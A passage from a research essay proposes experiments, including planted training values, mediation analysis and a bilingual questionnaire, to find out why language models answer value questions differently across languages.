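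Ko's failed attempt doesn't count against the audience explanation, because the direction represented a difference between scripts, not users. A better test would build the direction from English sentences such as "I am from Taiwan" and then apply it to Chinese prompts. Researchers would also need to add random directions of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance can change an answer. They should also test the steered model on arithmetic or geography to check that it still works properly.

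### Planting opposite values in two languages

Researchers can control the attitudes in a small model's training text, whereas nobody can trace all the attitudes in a commercial model's. Gaber and colleagues planted invented facts in bilingual models and also trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens. Researchers could plant values in the same way, and any difference between the answers in the two copies would then have to come from the planted text or from chance.

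Suppose the texts discuss invented dilemmas, such as whether to share a harvest with strangers before one's own family has eaten. In one version of the experiment, all the writers are anonymous. Those who write in the first copy of English approve of sharing, and those who write in the second disapprove. If the model learns to give opposite answers in the two copies, then text can produce a language effect without any information about the writers.

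In another version, every text says whether its writer is a Northerner or a Southerner. Northerners always approve and Southerners never do, whichever language they use. Northerners write 90% of the texts in the first language and 10% of those in the second. If the prompt doesn't say which group the writer belongs to, a model that predicts well will approve 90% of the time in the first language and 10% in the second, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the prompt says the writer is a Northerner, the same model should always approve in both languages, with no gap. Any gap that remains measures how much the model still relies on the language when it has better information.

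Experiments on a model with only pretraining would test the speaker version of the audience explanation, because such a model continues text and doesn't advise anyone. To test accommodation, researchers would add a short post-training stage that rewards replies suited to the user's people, then ask about dilemmas that the stage didn't cover.

The training schedule can also create differences. Mukherjee and colleagues matched their models on the amount of training and also checked whether it mattered that the models had been trained on the same English documents. For planted values, a simpler safeguard is to train a second model with the values swapped between the languages. If the answers swap too, the schedule can't be the cause.

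This experiment can show what kinds of training text produce a language effect, but not which process is at work in a large chatbot, because the chatbot may be much better at inferring who is writing.

### Adding or removing text in one language

Continued training on an existing model is cheaper than training a new one. In the main published example, which covers political attitudes towards China, Waight and colleagues trained Llama on extra Chinese text. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Chinese texts about family duty or religion, and train another copy of the model on English translations of the same texts. The corpus explanation predicts that each copy will change mainly in the language of its new text.

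The comparison needs a control: a copy of the model trained on neutral text. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training on neutral sentences alone moved three models' choices towards positive beliefs by 14 to 24 percentage points. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the whole change to the beliefs they were trying to instil.

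Removing text tests the corpus explanation more directly, because it would show whether a model still has the attitude if it has never read the relevant pages. But it requires new pretraining, and a filter that removes religious pages from Arabic text would also remove much of the history and literature. A third copy, trained with an equal amount of unrelated Arabic text removed instead, would show how much of the change comes from losing text of any kind.

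Developers sometimes add value-laden text during post-training. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tested several Arabic models whose training in cultural values had been almost entirely in Arabic. It gave these and other models 1,623 Arabic prompts and rated how culturally appropriate their answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. When the prompts were translated into English or Chinese, the ratings fell for every model but one. This could mean that values learned in Arabic don't carry over to other languages.

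However, Gemini 3.1, which is not an Arabic model, showed a similar drop, from 3.92 in Arabic to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. A model that adapts to its audience might also follow Arab customs less closely when someone writes in English. Adding "I am from Jordan" to the English prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Before and after post-training

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so researchers can check when a language effect appears. If it comes from pretraining text, it should exist before post-training, and largely uniform post-training should reduce it. If models learn to accommodate users because raters reward it, the effect should grow during post-training. The speaker version of the audience explanation is harder to test this way, since a model can learn to imitate typical speakers during pretraining.

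Zahraei and colleagues compared four stages of OLMo 3, from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. Changing refusal rates complicate any such comparison. Over the three stages of post-training, the 32-billion-parameter version refused 9.3%, 18.6% and 35.7% of sensitive questions. The accuracy of the answers it did give, measured against survey averages, rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then barely changed.

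If refusals rise faster in one language than in another, the remaining answers are no longer comparable. Researchers could compare only the questions that the model answers in both languages at every stage. They could also follow Zahraei and colleagues and read the probabilities of the answer options at the point where the model begins to refuse. These probabilities are reliable only when averaged across questions, because the probabilities for a single question change when the options are relabeled.

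Models without post-training are also poor at answering questionnaires, as Labat and colleagues found, so it may be better to give the model at each training stage the start of an advice column and compare the continuations. Each stage also needs its own estimate of how much wording alone changes the answers. Otherwise, a model that has only become more consistent will seem to have lost a cultural difference.

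### Splitting a language effect into its parts

Several of these experiments provide data for a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the model's inference about its audience. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people ask a model in Hindi whether adult children should live near their parents, and 1,000 ask in English. The wording of the question varies, and researchers know whether the model infers that each user is Indian.

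| Prompt language | Model infers an Indian user | Model infers another user | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 900 conversations, 75% agree | 100 conversations, 45% agree | 72% |
| English | 200 conversations, 65% agree | 800 conversations, 35% agree | 41% |

Hindi raises agreement by 31 percentage points in total. It raises the share of users the model classifies as Indian from 20% to 90%, and within each language, classifying a user as Indian raises agreement by 30 points. The inferred audience therefore accounts for 0.70 × 30 = 21 points of the total effect. The other 10 points are the direct effect, which is how much Hindi raises agreement among users the model classifies the same way.

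Now suppose that a researcher had used only one wording in each language and found a difference of 38 points. The additional 7 points are noise:

38 = 21 (audience) + 10 (direct) + 7 (noise)

Adding wordings of a question reduces the noise much faster than running the same wording more times. If rewording a question typically shifts agreement by 12 points, 100 answers per language to a single wording give the estimated language effect a standard error of about 18 points. Spreading the same 100 answers over ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 8 points.

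The split depends on measuring the audience accurately. If the researchers' method misclassified a random quarter of Indian users and of other users, it would count 70% of the Hindi users and 35% of the English users as Indian, shrinking the difference from 70 points to 35. Each measured group would also contain both Indian and other users, so the difference in agreement between the groups would fall from 30 points to about 6 in Hindi and 11 in English, or 8.5 on average.

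The estimate for the audience part is then 0.35 × 8.5, or about 3 points, and the direct part appears to be 28. The model hasn't changed, and most of the language effect still passes through its guess about the user, but the researchers would conclude that the audience hardly matters and that the corpus explanation is right. If they asked the model for the user's nationality and it always declined to say, the estimate for the audience part would be exactly zero.

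A probe can fail in the opposite way. If it has learned to detect Hindi instead of Indian users, it will classify everyone who writes in Hindi as Indian and everyone who writes in English as something else. Researchers then can't compare the two groups within one language, so they can't separate the effect of the audience from that of the language.

Some problems remain even if researchers measure the model's guess about the audience perfectly. Something else, such as the formality of the prompt, may influence both the guess and the answer, so experiments that change the audience directly are more convincing than ones that only observe it. The audience may also matter more in one language than in the other, so that the size of each part depends on which language the researchers use as the baseline. The direct part still includes everything else the model infers about users that the researchers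 didn't measure.

### The cheapest set of experiments

One questionnaire given to finished models could mostly separate the three explanations. Chinese is a good choice because text can be switched between simplified and traditional script without translation. Researchers could ask 50 questions about everyday values, plus a few about Taiwan to check that the method can detect a known effect. Every question would have ten wordings in English and ten in Chinese, with each Chinese wording in both scripts. The prompts would state that the user comes from Taiwan, mainland China or the United States, or give no country.

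With two runs per prompt, the 50 questions require 12,000 short answers from each model. That is less than a tenth of the 138,240 prompts that Labat and colleagues used per model. The results would be read in this order:

1. If the languages and scripts differ no more than the wordings do, the instability explanation is enough, and the researchers can stop.
2. If they differ more, but the difference disappears once the user states a country, the audience explanation is right for that model.
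3. If the difference remains, the cause is either the text itself or some finer guess about the user.

Only the last result requires training a model. Researchers would continue pretraining three copies of one small open model. Two copies would get the same texts in Traditional characters, which favor one side of some of the 50 questions. For one of these copies, the writers would be anonymous, and for the other, the texts would describe them as Americans. The third copy would get neutral texts. Researchers would then repeat the questionnaire with each copy.

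If both value-laden copies change their answers mainly in Traditional characters, whichever country the user states, the training text is affecting answers through the language, as the corpus explanation predicts. If the copy with American writers changes its answers mainly for American users, in both English and Chinese, the model has learned to associate the values with people, and the audience explanation can account for the remaining difference.
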